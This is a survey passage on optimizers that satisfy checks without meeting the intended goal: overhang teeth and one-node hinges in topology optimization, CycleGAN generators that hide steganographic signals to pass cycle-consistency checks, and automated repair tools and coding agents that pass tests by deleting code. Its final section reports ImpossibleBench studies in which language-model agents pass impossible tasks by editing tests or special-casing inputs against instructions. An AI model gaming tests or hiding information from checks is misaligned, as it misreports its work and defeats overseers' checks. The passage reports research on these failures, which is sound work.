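For cantilevers filling 50% or 65% of the space, compliance was close to that of designs from an earlier method with a fixed 3 × 3 mask. At 35%, compliance was 12.8% lower, and the structure therefore stiffer, although the paper warns against expecting the same gain elsewhere. A large mask can't be used throughout, because it may cover several surfaces at once and measure none of their angles correctly.

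All ten runs ended with the same 3 × 3 check, so a toothed design that passed after one run would have passed after any other. The larger starting masks led the optimizer to a different solution but did not make teeth unacceptable. *Topology optimization for additive manufacturing with length scale, overhang, and building orientation* (2022) also attributes the problem of parts that have the right slope but may not support themselves to the gradient being local.

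Garcke and colleagues give an explanation that doesn't depend on how the design developed. Suppose a surface facing in direction n has a penalty γ(n) per unit length, as a surface in physics may have an energy that depends on its direction. A flat underside of length L can then be compared with a tooth whose sides have lengths l₁ and l₂ and face in directions n₁ and n₂. Because the two sides start and end at the same points as the flat edge, l₁n₁ + l₂n₂ = Ln. If γ is convex, it follows that:

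L γ(n) ≤ l₁ γ(n₁) + l₂ γ(n₂)

Breaking up the flat edge therefore never reduces the total penalty. If γ is not convex, the inequality can fail, and a zigzag may have a lower penalty than a straight line. Allaire and colleagues used a non-convex penalty when they first examined the problem in their 2017 paper, *Structural optimization under overhang constraints imposed by additive manufacturing technologies*.

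To test this, Garcke and colleagues removed the loads and started from a wavy, roughly horizontal surface. With a convex penalty, the waves died away. With a non-convex one, the surface kept a zigzag shape. Their formulas give the following totals for an underside of length L, with the settings used in the experiment and a limit of 60 degrees instead of 45:

| Penalty | Flat underside | Teeth with 60-degree sides |
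|---|---|---|
| Convex | 2.1 L | 2.2 L |
| Non-convex | 4 L | 2 L |

Teeth formed in this experiment without any thin supports to tear, so torn supports are not necessary for teeth. The shape of the penalty does not fully explain them either, since Garaigordobil and colleagues could get many teeth or none with the same final check. Most likely, teeth in density-based methods often start as torn supports, and the optimizer keeps them because of the surface penalty. This is a guess, because neither group tried the other's remedy.

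### Penalties on the surface

A convex penalty removes the advantage of teeth, but by the same inequality it also removes the advantage of a single large arch. With the settings in the table, an arch with 60-degree sides also scores 2.2L, slightly worse than the unprintable flat underside. The convex penalty can therefore discourage wide undersides in general, but it doesn't reward turning a flat one into a printable arch.

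As Garcke and colleagues strengthened the convex penalty on a cantilever, its internal struts became steeper, and at the strongest setting in one series the struts disappeared. In a bridge design, the overall shape hardly changed, but the underside developed sharper corners.

Another option is to add a penalty on the total length of the boundary, which teeth increase by 41% however small they are. Allaire and colleagues' original penalty for a surface at an angle s below 45 degrees is (cos s − cos 45°)² per unit length. Suppose this has weight w and boundary length has weight μ. A toothed underside spanning a horizontal distance L then has the penalty:

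L × [μ + w (cos s − cos 45°)²] / cos s

This is smallest when cos² s = 1/2 + μ/w. Without a length penalty, the best teeth have 45-degree sides. The best angle falls to 30 degrees when μ is a quarter of w, and the teeth disappear only when μ is at least half of w. This calculation ignores stiffness and the amount of material, but it shows that a weak length penalty may flatten the teeth without removing them.

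Like the convex penalty, a length penalty strong enough to remove teeth also removes the reward for an arch, because an arch and a row of teeth with the same slope have the same length. *Nonlocal approximation of the anisotropic perimeter and application to topology optimization* (2025) develops a new way to approximate boundary penalties that depend on direction and applies it to overhangs.

### Wider filters and a detector for tips

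Qian suppressed the teeth with a wider filter. In a cantilever test, the undersides had teeth when the filter radius was 3 elements. The finest teeth faded at a radius of 15, and none remained at 25. Qian suggests that the elements were too coarse to analyse the sharp teeth accurately, and that a wide filter made an oscillating boundary an inefficient use of material.

A wide filter also blurs the design, which encourages another shortcut. P depends on changes in density, so an area of uniform grey adds nothing to it. Qian had seen this problem in a related test that limited the length of all undersides, whatever their angle. The optimizer reduced P from 6.48 to the permitted 2.0 partly by filling the middle of a beam with intermediate densities, and compliance rose from 208.57 to 353.85. Adding a limit on greyness removed the grey area and lowered compliance to 299.71. An extra constraint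 can't improve the best possible solution, so the optimizer must have been stuck at a poor solution before the limit was added.

On the cantilever, a wide filter with a strict greyness limit gave a crude design with a compliance of 7,113.86, compared with 58.11 without an overhang rule. Adding a projection made the combination workable, with compliance ranging from 61.58 for a limit of 15 degrees to 178.76 for a limit of 75 degrees.

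A more selective approach looks for the tips of the teeth. Mezzadri's *Density derivative-based approaches for overhang control in topology optimization in 3D-printing*, a talk on joint work with Qian, identifies a tip by how density changes along a horizontal line. At a tip, density is highest at the centre and falls on both sides, and the surface faces straight down. Density follows the opposite pattern in the gap between two teeth, but also at the top of an ordinary hole, so the method looks only for tips.

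When a design has tips, the optimizer can widen the filter along the downward-facing surfaces, and once the tips are gone it can narrow the filter everywhere. On a three-dimensional cantilever, the design with teeth had an objective value of 41,382, where lower is better. The selective filter raised this by 3.6%, to 42,852, while a wide filter everywhere raised it by 57%, to 64,989. Unlike the boundary penalties, the tip test also distinguishes fifty small teeth, which have fifty hanging tips, from an arch between posts, which has none.

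### Simulating the printer

The angle rule leaves out the order in which the printer works. Allaire and colleagues put it back by considering the unfinished part at every height h. For each height, they calculate how much the part built so far would deform under its own weight, and they add up the results:

P_sw = ∫ j(c_h) dh

Here c_h is the compliance of the unfinished part under gravity, and j is a smooth function that controls how the heights are combined. The constraint required the total for the MBB beam to fall to 50%, 30% or 10% of its value for the unconstrained design.

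The new check was closer to the physics than the angle penalty and gave better results, but large, completely flat overhangs remained. The model assumed that the printer lays down each layer instantaneously, so a flat bar appeared all at once, already attached at both ends, and was not especially weak. A real printer has to lay the material over empty space bit by bit, which makes flat overhangs difficult to print.

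The revised version applies an artificial load only to the top slice of each unfinished part, which penalises flat overhangs more heavily. On a three-dimensional bridge, with the total limited to 10% of its original value, several small overhangs remained near the top. The calculations are also slow because each height needs its own analysis, but *Structural optimization under overhang constraints imposed by additive manufacturing processes* outlines an algorithm to speed them up.

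Garcke and colleagues describe a simpler method, due to Langelaar, that checks the densities row by row and removes any element that the row below doesn't support. On the toothed bar, it would delete the lowest row of each tooth, then the row above, and so on until most of the bar was gone. The optimizer would calculate the stiffness of what was left, so the teeth would no longer keep the bar in the design. This filter models only geometric support, not heat or warping, but it does trace each element's support down to the plate.

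### Hinges with no width

Another local flaw appears in the design of *compliant mechanisms*, which are single pieces of material that move by bending, such as plastic tweezers. The designer usually asks for as much movement as possible at one point when a force acts at another. An ideal joint for this transmits force but turns freely.

A thin strip comes close. If it has thickness t, length l and depth d, and the material has stiffness E, then:

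stretching stiffness = E d t / l

bending stiffness = E d t³ / 12 l

Making the strip ten times thinner removes 90% of its resistance to stretching but 99.9% of its resistance to bending. If the optimizer scores designs on movement, thinning the joint further therefore improves the score.

In a grid of square elements, the extreme case is a *one-node hinge*, where two solid elements touch only at a corner. The finite-element model calculates displacements at nodes, and the two elements share the one at that corner. The model therefore transmits force through it as if the pieces were firmly attached, but lets them rotate around it almost freely. The hinge passes the check because it produces a large calculated movement, and it needs no material for the joint.

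In the exact equations of elasticity, a contact with no width has no stiffness and can't carry a force. Suppose a joint in a plate 10 mm thick must carry 100 N. If the joint is 1 mm wide, the stress is 10 megapascals. At 0.1 mm it is 100 megapascals, and at 0.01 mm it is 1,000, enough to break common aluminium alloys. The stress grows without limit as the width approaches zero. A finer grid doesn't help, because the optimizer can form the same hinge between two smaller elements.

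Poulsen (2002), in *A simple scheme to prevent checkerboard patterns and one-node connected hinges in topology optimization*, adds a single constraint based on the four elements around each node. Call their densities a and b in the upper row and c and d in the lower row. The test can be written with a function that is zero when y lies between x and z:

m(x, y, z) = |x − y| + |y − z| − |x − z|

Ignoring direction, there are four paths from an element through a neighbour to the diagonally opposite element: a–b–d, a–c–d, b–a–c and b–d–c. The node is acceptable if density rises or falls steadily along at least one of them. In that case m is zero for that path, so the product of the four values is also zero. At a one-node hinge, a and d are 1 while b and c are 0, so each value of m is 2 and the product is 16. The constraint keeps the sum of these products over all nodes close to zero.

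This prevents the corner contact but only raises the minimum joint width from zero to one element. A neck that thin passes the test, much like the one-pixel bridge across a broken vessel, and it becomes thinner on a finer grid.

Engineers now commonly deal with this by setting a minimum width that doesn't depend on the grid. *On projection methods, convergence and robust formulations in topology optimization* (Wang, Lazarov and Sigmund, 2011) describes a widely used method that applies three projection thresholds to the same filtered densities, producing the intended design, a slightly thinner version and a slightly thicker one. The optimizer improves whichever of the three performs worst. A point hinge vanishes in the thinner version, which disconnects the mechanism and gives the design a poor score.

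The 2022 paper on length scale and overhangs also uses filtering to set minimum sizes for solid parts and cavities. A minimum width prevents the optimizer from gaining by making a joint arbitrarily thin, but it doesn't guarantee that the joint is strong enough, since that depends on the load.

### Connectivity control in 2026

Two papers from 2026 bring persistent homology, the method of tracking pieces and holes across brightness thresholds, into topology optimization, with density in place of brightness. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent homology-based explicit topological control for 2D topology optimization with MMA*, minimise the following sum:

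½ F·U + μ₀ C₀ + μ₁ C₁

C₀ penalises surplus pieces, and C₁ penalises holes beyond a number the designer chooses. If there are too many holes, the method works on the smallest ones first. The designer also sets the usual limit on the amount of material.

*Explicit topology control in isogeometric topology optimization using persistent homology* (Yin, Li and Lin, 2026) extends the approach to three dimensions and controls separate pieces, tunnels and enclosed cavities. Enclosed cavities matter because some printing processes can't produce them. Earlier methods nearly always removed holes by filling them, which can take a lot of material. Yin and colleagues fill a feature or cut it away, whichever requires the smaller change in density.

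Suppose elements count as solid above a density of 0.5. A loose piece has a maximum density of 0.9, and the weakest element on the best path to the main part has a density of 0.4. Removing the piece requires lowering its maximum density by 0.4, while joining it to the main part requires raising the weakest element's density by only 0.1, so the method joins it. If the two densities were 0.6 and 0.1, the method would remove the piece instead.

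Neither rule accounts for thickness. In Li, Gao and colleagues' formulation, C₀ and C₁ depend on the densities at which features appear and disappear, and no other term sets a minimum width. Yin and colleagues choose between cutting and filling based on the change in density at critical points, the same quantity that a thin bridge keeps small in image segmentation. They aim to change the geometry as little as possible, which protects the part's mechanical performance but also favours slender connections.

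One advantage over segmentation is that the objective includes compliance, so thickening a connection that carries a load improves the objective. Both methods also describe density with smooth curves or surfaces controlled by a limited number of coefficients, which should make very thin lines harder to produce. But compliance covers only the loads the designer specified. If a connection carries little of those loads, thickening it barely improves the objective, and an unexpected sideways force could break it. A link one-seventh as thick as intended has one-seventh of the intended stiffness in tension and 1/343 in bending, but the number of connected pieces is the same.

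## Image translation: hidden signals that satisfy cycle consistency

Image translation turns one kind of picture into another while keeping its content, for example an aerial photograph into a street map. Training is simplest with matched pairs, such as a photograph and a map of the same place. For many tasks, such as turning horses into zebras, no matched pairs exist. *Unpaired* translation trains on two separate collections, with no record of which photograph matches which map.

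CycleGAN, a method from 2017, trains four networks together. One *generator*, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two *discriminators*, one for maps and one for photographs, learn to tell generated pictures from real ones. Each generator learns to produce pictures that the matching discriminator classifies as real.

The discriminators don't tie a map to its photograph. F could turn a photograph of a harbour into a convincing map of a mountain village, and the discriminator would accept it. CycleGAN therefore adds a *cycle-consistency loss*, which measures how much a picture changes on a round trip:

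L_cyc = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the bars stand for the total pixel-by-pixel difference between two pictures. The structural constraint is that the map and the photograph show the same place, and the round trip is used to check this. Designers hope that F will carry the photograph's content visibly, for instance by drawing a building where the photograph has a roof. But the loss compares only the first and last pictures of the round trip, not the map between them.

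### Roof details from a blank map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 passes through the data. They then used it to convert new photographs to maps and back. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. The same effect occurred with nearly every photograph, and with other collections of images. When they raised the local contrast of the generated maps, they found a fine texture in areas that had looked blank.

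To find out how the texture worked, they added random noise z to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructions changed, averaging over 50 photographs:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

V nearly reached its maximum when the noise had an amplitude of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is too small a change for people to see. When the noise was smooth, so that neighbouring pixels shifted together, V quickly fell to its minimum and the reconstruction stayed intact. G therefore relied on fine differences between nearby pixels. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

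In another test, they pasted a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees, so the small signals could be combined by addition. Adding the same change to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree.

The change to the map extended far beyond the position of the tree, although G could still reconstruct the tree after Chu and colleagues masked out the distant pixels. Unlike a one-pixel bridge across a broken vessel, this shortcut isn't local, because the hidden signal as a whole covers the map. However, noise at about 1% of the brightness range obscures the signal, which suggests that the edit is still small, at about 1% of that range.

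Both generators contribute to the shortcut. Chu and colleagues showed that a faint change to almost any map could make G produce a photograph of their choice. The change needed became smaller as training went on, so G was becoming more sensitive to the signal while F was learning to encode it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes this as collusion. It can arise without planning because gradient descent adjusts both networks to lower the same loss. Chu and colleagues advise caution with any loss that chains networks together, which would include consistency losses on a language model's activations (its internal values).

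### Why an honest map fails the check

A perfect round trip requires F to give every photograph a different map, because G can't turn one map into two photographs. Real maps leave out roof colours, trees and cars, so many photographs share the same correct map.

Suppose half of all roofs have brightness 0.2 and half have 0.8, and a correct map draws every roof at 0.50. The best G can do is guess a value in between, which gives an average error of 0.3. Now let F draw the dark roofs at 0.50 and the bright ones at 0.51, and let G compute:

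roof brightness = 0.2 + 60 × (map value − 0.50)

The reconstruction error falls to zero, even though the two greys look the same to a person. The factor of 60 also explains the noise test, because noise of 0.01 in the map now changes the reconstructed roof by 0.6.

A picture has plenty of room for such a signal. A 256 × 256 colour picture contains 196,608 numbers. If each number can be one level too low, correct or one level too high, the picture can carry about 312,000 hidden bits, or 39 kilobytes. That is usually more than a good-quality JPEG of an aerial photograph with the same dimensions takes up.

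An exact round trip is therefore impossible through a map without a hidden signal, so every solution that fully satisfies the check defeats its purpose. Training doesn't require the loss to reach zero, so the model could still produce a map without a hidden signal and make a best guess for the roofs. But this always leaves an error that a hidden signal would remove.

Translating a map into a satellite image and back has the same problem, because maps contain place names and satellite images do not. In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe models that turn a map into a normal-looking satellite image and then restore the correct town names. They call a class of object *unmatchable* if it has no equivalent in the other kind of image, and point out that a model can reconstruct such objects only by using a hidden signal.

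### Hidden signals that nothing forces

A faint texture does little harm to someone who only wants to look at the map, but it also means the round trip no longer tests whether the map is right, which is a greater problem.

In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) found errors of this kind in microscopy. To make training data for a network that outlines cell nuclei, they drew masks of random ellipses and used CycleGAN to turn each mask into a realistic microscope image. In one severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, but translating it back reproduced the original mask, with all its nuclei, almost perfectly.

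The information argument doesn't explain this case, because a microscope image can easily show every nucleus in a mask. Utz and colleagues suggest that missing nuclei hardly affect the discriminator, because an image with fewer nuclei looks just as real. The generator could therefore leave nuclei out and still satisfy the cycle loss by hiding a copy of them in the image.

Face editing gives a similar result. In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) used StarGAN, an earlier network, to add glasses to a face. The output had glasses but had lost the wrinkles and moles. When they used the same network to remove the glasses, nearly all of the lost details returned. A picture of someone in glasses can show wrinkles, so again the edit did not require hiding them. The hidden signal also interfered with later edits. When the second edit was supposed to make a different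 change, the network tended to return the original face instead.

### Disturbing the signal

Some fixes alter the image between the two generators. Gao and colleagues changed the generated face before it was translated back, and changed the target in the same way. Flips, colour changes, and rotations combined with shifts and scaling all failed to stop the hiding. This makes sense for flips and rotations, which move the signal with the image and leave it readable.

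Random noise disrupts the hidden signal directly, and it did reduce the hiding, but it also gave the worst picture quality of the four changes. Gao and colleagues measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower scores are better. The score was 6.06 with noise and between 5.15 and 5.49 with the other changes.

Chu and colleagues found the signal in the fine detail, so Utz and colleagues removed that detail. They split each generated image into components of different frequencies, from broad gradients to pixel-level patterns, and deleted the highest 50% when computing the cycle loss. The discriminator still received the full image, so the generator still had to produce realistic texture.

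Utz and colleagues then trained a segmentation network on the generated images and tested it on real ones. The labels were the masks from the return trip, so any nucleus hidden from view became a wrong label. The table gives percentages for the more varied of their two datasets. *Precision* is the share of detected nuclei that are real, *recall* is the share of real nuclei detected, and F1 combines the two. The stricter test requires a closer match between the outlines.

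| Repair | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Added noise | 87.0 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 44.5 |
| Denoising network | 92.3 | 62.8 | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Frequency filter | 94.0 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 67.4 |

The filter mainly reduced false detections and made the outlines more accurate. It didn't help the network find more nuclei. Adding noise seemed to remove the hidden signal, but it made training so unstable that F1 varied by 37 points over three runs. The denoising network, which earlier researchers had proposed, left some of the signal. On the second dataset, where there was less hidden signal even without the filter, the filter raised F1 from 92.1 to 94.1, and from 77.3 to 85.7 on the stricter test.

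Even with the filter, the generated images did not fully match the original masks, but translating them back now gave masks of what the images actually showed. This was enough to make good training data, but not for someone who needed an image faithful to a particular mask. The filter also doesn't remove lower frequencies. Utz and colleagues saw no hidden signal there, though a network under more pressure might use those frequencies to hide one.

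### A separate channel for what the picture can't show

Another approach, which Chu and colleagues suggested, is to add a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels. F could store the roof details there, so training would be less likely to teach it to hide them in the colours.

Wu and colleagues built StegoGAN for image translation where some content appears in only one of the two types of image. When it translates a map into a photograph, a small additional network marks the map features that have no equivalent in photographs. StegoGAN leaves those features out of the photograph and passes them directly to the generator that rebuilds the map. It also adds faint noise to the photograph to destroy any signal hidden there.

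StegoGAN was mainly meant to stop networks from inventing things. If most maps in the training set have place names, a generator tends to write false names on its maps to satisfy the discriminator. In tests on translating between two types of brain scan, all from healthy people, StegoGAN produced false tumours in 1.1 of every 10,000 pixels, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN. On French maps, it drew 74.8% of pixels within five brightness levels of the true map, compared with 57.6%.

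StegoGAN's loss penalizes the number of features marked as unmatchable, because otherwise the network could send all of the content through the side channel. Removing the penalty raised FID on a set of Google maps from 77.3 to 271.1. The designer must also choose the size of the penalty, and Wu and colleagues admit that what counts as unmatchable is partly subjective.

Gao and colleagues' repair also sends the fine detail of the input face directly to the last layers of the generator, and a second discriminator checks that the output has realistic fine detail. FID fell to 4.04. This works for faces because the wrinkles belong in the edited picture, but the same repair would copy the dots on a roof onto a map, where they don't belong.

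### Dropping the return trip

A designer can also stop requiring the model to rebuild details that the map doesn't contain. Wu and colleagues mention methods that keep the cycle loss for the simpler kind of image and omit it for the richer kind. For photographs and maps, that would mean removing the term ‖G(F(x)) − x‖.

Contrastive Unpaired Translation (CUT) has no return trip at all. It compares small patches of the output with patches of the source, and rewards a match between patches in the same position. Wu and colleagues' results on the French maps allow a comparison with CycleGAN:

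| Method | Pixels within 2 levels | Pixels within 5 levels | Typical error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 15.1% | 57.6% | 27.0 |
| CUT | 46.7% | 55.8% | 30.5 |
| StegoGAN | 66.1% | 74.8% | 22.5 |

CycleGAN drew 42.5% of pixels between two and five levels away from the true value, compared with about 9% for each of the other methods. A hidden signal with an amplitude of about three levels would produce this pattern, but so would a slight error in the background colour. CUT's overall error was larger than CycleGAN's, so removing the return trip did not make the maps more accurate.

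Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCycleFlow*, report a much larger difference in FID. In turning photographs into maps, CycleGAN scored 382.6 and CUT 82.6, but in the opposite direction they were almost equal, at 56.2 and 54.3. The cycle loss may not be why CycleGAN did badly in the direction that loses information. DistanceGAN also did badly, scoring 329.8 without translating images back, and Zhou and colleagues' own method scored 74.5 even though it does translate them back. They trained each method only once, so some of the worst scores may be failed runs.

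### Current methods

The original cycle loss is still widely used. *Where the Cost Falls* (2026) calls it part of the dominant approach to unpaired translation and warns that fine detail can drift. *Virtual Chromoendoscopy with Tunable Visibility Enhancement* (2026) applies it to endoscopy images. *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* (2026) acknowledges that CUT often preserves tissue structure better and adds less false detail, but uses CycleGAN for microscope images, partly because it is simpler.

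Some newer methods change the generator and keep the round trip. Zhou and colleagues use one network, v, for both directions. It adds a change v(x, 0) to a photograph to make a map, and subtracts a change v(y, 1) from a map to make a photograph. The round trip is perfect only if:

v(F(x), 1) = v(x, 0)

The network must therefore infer from the map alone exactly what it changed in the photograph, including any dots it removed from a roof. A hidden signal would help with this as much as it does in CycleGAN. Adding the cycle loss to the basic version improved average FID over ten tasks from 69.9 to 61.7. But Zhou and colleagues report only FID and a similar score, and neither detects hidden signals or measures whether a map matches its photograph.

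In *CycleDiff*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) combine the cycle loss with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They add a second loss that compares the features a recognition network finds in the original and the reconstruction. Neither loss checks the translated picture itself, so a hidden signal there would satisfy both. For animals and faces, they also measure how much structure the translated picture shares with its source, which is closer to testing what the cycle loss is meant to achieve.

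Other recent methods avoid the round trip. *PRISM* (2026) describes several that steer a diffusion model towards realistic pictures while keeping the content of the source. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (Liu, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes both the cycle loss and the discriminators. An encoder, trained beforehand to capture shapes but not colour or contrast, encodes the structure of the source picture. A separate model then generates a picture of the target kind from that encoding. The encoder stays fixed while the second model learns, so the two can't develop a private code as F and G do.

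Liu and colleagues tested the method by turning MRI scans into CT scans and comparing the results with real CT scans of the same patients. The method scored 0.810 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, and CycleGAN scored 0.657. Unlike a round trip, this comparison independently tests whether the translation does what was intended. The method still depends on the encoder, because any content missing from the encoder's description can't reach the translated picture.

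## Program repair and coding agents: passing tests by deleting or special-casing

Like the cycle loss, software tests check only the start and end of a process. They run a program on a few chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, regardless of how the program produced them.

A program is correct if it does the right thing on every input it could receive. There are usually far too many inputs to try, so programmers write a *test suite*, a collection of inputs with their expected outputs. Correctness is the structural constraint, and the test suite is the check. This works fairly well for human programmers, who usually know what the code is for and want the rest of it to keep working, but an automatic repair program may have only the tests to guide it.

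### Three patches for one bug

The following Python function should report whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, but years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. (The % sign gives the remainder after division.)

```
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The programmer forgot the rule about 400. Suppose there are three tests: 2000 is a leap year, 2023 is not, and 2024 is. The function fails the first test and passes the other two. Each of these patches makes it pass all three:

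| Patch | Size | Visible tests | Held-out test: 1900 | Held-out test: 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the branch for years ending in 00 | 2 lines removed | 3 of 3 | Wrong | Right |
| Begin with `return year in (2000, 2024)` | 1 line added | 3 of 3 | Right | Wrong |
| Add `and year % 400 != 0` to the condition | 1 line changed | 3 of 3 | Right | Right |

The deletion makes every year ending in 00 a leap year. The hard-coded patch lists examples instead of applying the rule, so it gets 2028 wrong. Researchers call such patches *overfitted* because they pass the tests used to find them but fail on other inputs. Each held-out test catches only one of the two bad patches.

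The correct fix is as small as the shortcuts in lines of code, but it is harder to find. Deletion requires no new code, and hard-coding requires only the expected answers, which are in the tests. The correct fix requires the number 400, which appears in neither the function nor the tests.

### How GenProg searches for a patch

GenProg is a repair program for software written in the language C. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), describe a version that works as follows:

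1. It runs the tests and records which statements each test executes. A statement gets a weight of 1 if only failing tests execute it, 0.1 if passing tests execute it too, and 0 if no test does.
2. It creates a population of patches, each with one random edit. For each edit, it picks a statement in proportion to the weights. With equal probability, it deletes the statement, inserts another one before it, or replaces it. Any new statement is a copy of one from elsewhere in the same program.
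3. It scores each patch by the number of tests passed. The tests that originally failed count double. To save time, it uses only a random sample of the others.
4. It selects patches with high scores, mixes the edits of pairs of them, and makes further random edits.
5. It stops when a patch passes the full test suite or time runs out.

GenProg's developers knew that a repair could pass a test by deleting useful code. *GenProg*, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, gives the example of a web server that an attacker could crash with a malformed request. A version that handles no requests doesn't crash, so it passes a test for the bug. The developers therefore added tests of ordinary behaviour, such as fetching the home page, but these protect only the features they cover.

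The leap-year function shows how strongly the search favours deletion. Only the failing test reaches `return False`, so that line has a weight of 1, while the other two statements have weights of 0.1. Deleting `return False` has the same effect as deleting the whole branch, because the program then continues to the last line. If GenProg worked on Python, about 31% of its first edits would delete either that line or the branch. It could not make the correct fix directly, because it copies and deletes whole statements and never edits inside a condition.

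In the real programs of the 2012 study, the weights added up to 110 on average. GenProg therefore had about one chance in 330 of deleting a particular statement of weight 1 with each edit. If there were 1,000 statements it could copy, its chance of inserting a particular one at that spot was one in 330,000. The effort in a random search depends mostly on the number of attempts needed, so finding a particular deletion takes much less effort than finding a particular insertion.

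### What the reported repairs did

Le Goues and colleagues tested GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. They reported that it repaired 55 of the bugs, at an average cost of $7.32 per successful repair.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, went back to the patches themselves. They call a patch *plausible* if it gives the right output on every test, and they judged whether each plausible patch was also correct. They did the same for two related systems, RSRepair and AE:

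| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Equivalent to one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. Many of the other plausible patches looked complicated, but almost all had the same effect as removing one statement or block, or making the program return or exit early.

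The 304 implausible patches had passed a weaker check than the researchers intended. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error, not whether the image was correct. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and used the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

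Some of the plausible patches were harmful. In libtiff, a safety check rejected input that it should have accepted. GenProg removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. In both cases a test exposed the faulty behaviour, but no test checked the useful behaviour that the patch removed.

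Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to find out how much deletion alone could achieve. It deletes statements, forces conditions to be always true or always false, and inserts early returns. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. It had at most 1,700 candidate patches to try for each bug, and it typically found a passing one within tens of minutes.

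Two of Kali's three correct patches deleted an "if" statement that the developers had also deleted, so deleting code can be a legitimate fix. Even Kali's wrong patches often pointed to the lines that needed changing, so Qi and colleagues recommend them as clues for programmers.

Le Goues and colleagues had checked repairs from an earlier version of GenProg, including against new variants of the attacks, and provisionally concluded that the repairs fixed the defects and kept the required functionality. But Qi and colleagues examined 11 bugs from the first two GenProg papers and found the patches for 9 of them incorrect. They also cite a separate study of Java programs in which only 8 of 42 plausible patches were clearly correct.

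Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed GenProg's bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added a test for each of those bugs, it produced no patches.

Tightening the check removed the shortcuts, but GenProg still could not reach the right fixes. The possible edits of a later system, SPR, included correct patches for 20 of the bugs, and GenProg could have made only 3 of them. The score also gave little guidance, because most bugs had a single failing test and a nearly right patch scored no better than no patch. Prophet, which uses past human patches to learn which edits are likely to be correct, fixed 14 of the bugs.

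### Tests that contradict the specification

Coding agents are language models that can read and edit files and run programs. They can write any code, including the correct fix, so a limited set of available edits no longer explains a bad patch. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing tests.

It is often hard to tell whether an agent's wrong patch was a shortcut or an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests so that no correct program can pass them. In one version of each task, a single expected value is wrong, for example 3 where the right answer is 2. In the other, the tests require two contradictory results. The instructions tell the agent to put the written specification ahead of the tests, so an agent that follows them scores 0%, and every pass counts as cheating.

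Zhong and colleagues made 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. They used a language model to alter the tests. For SWE-bench, they then discarded any altered test that either the original fix or an empty patch could pass. Agents could see and edit the tests, although they were told not to edit them, and could retry after a failure.

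On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value, but 2.9% of the time on the equivalent puzzles. GPT-4.1 rarely cheated, with 13 passes on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks across two agent setups. More capable models generally cheated more, although Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

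The agents used four kinds of methods: editing the tests, special-casing the tested inputs, changing how the program compares values, and making it return different outputs for the same input. Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four. Zhong and colleagues did not measure the size of the edits, but reversing one expected result in a test takes a single line.

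Among impossible tasks, agents cheated more on the easier ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents need more time to understand complicated code even if they intend to cheat. In the text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, agents cheated more when the games were harder, but they could also win those games honestly. An impossible task can't be passed honestly, so its difficulty affects only how hard it is to cheat.

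### Instructions and access to the tests

On the contradictory puzzles, the cheating rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change reduced o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%.

Confusion about the instructions can't explain all of the cheating. The loosest prompt asked the agents to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible. But when a second prompt left out the demand to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time.

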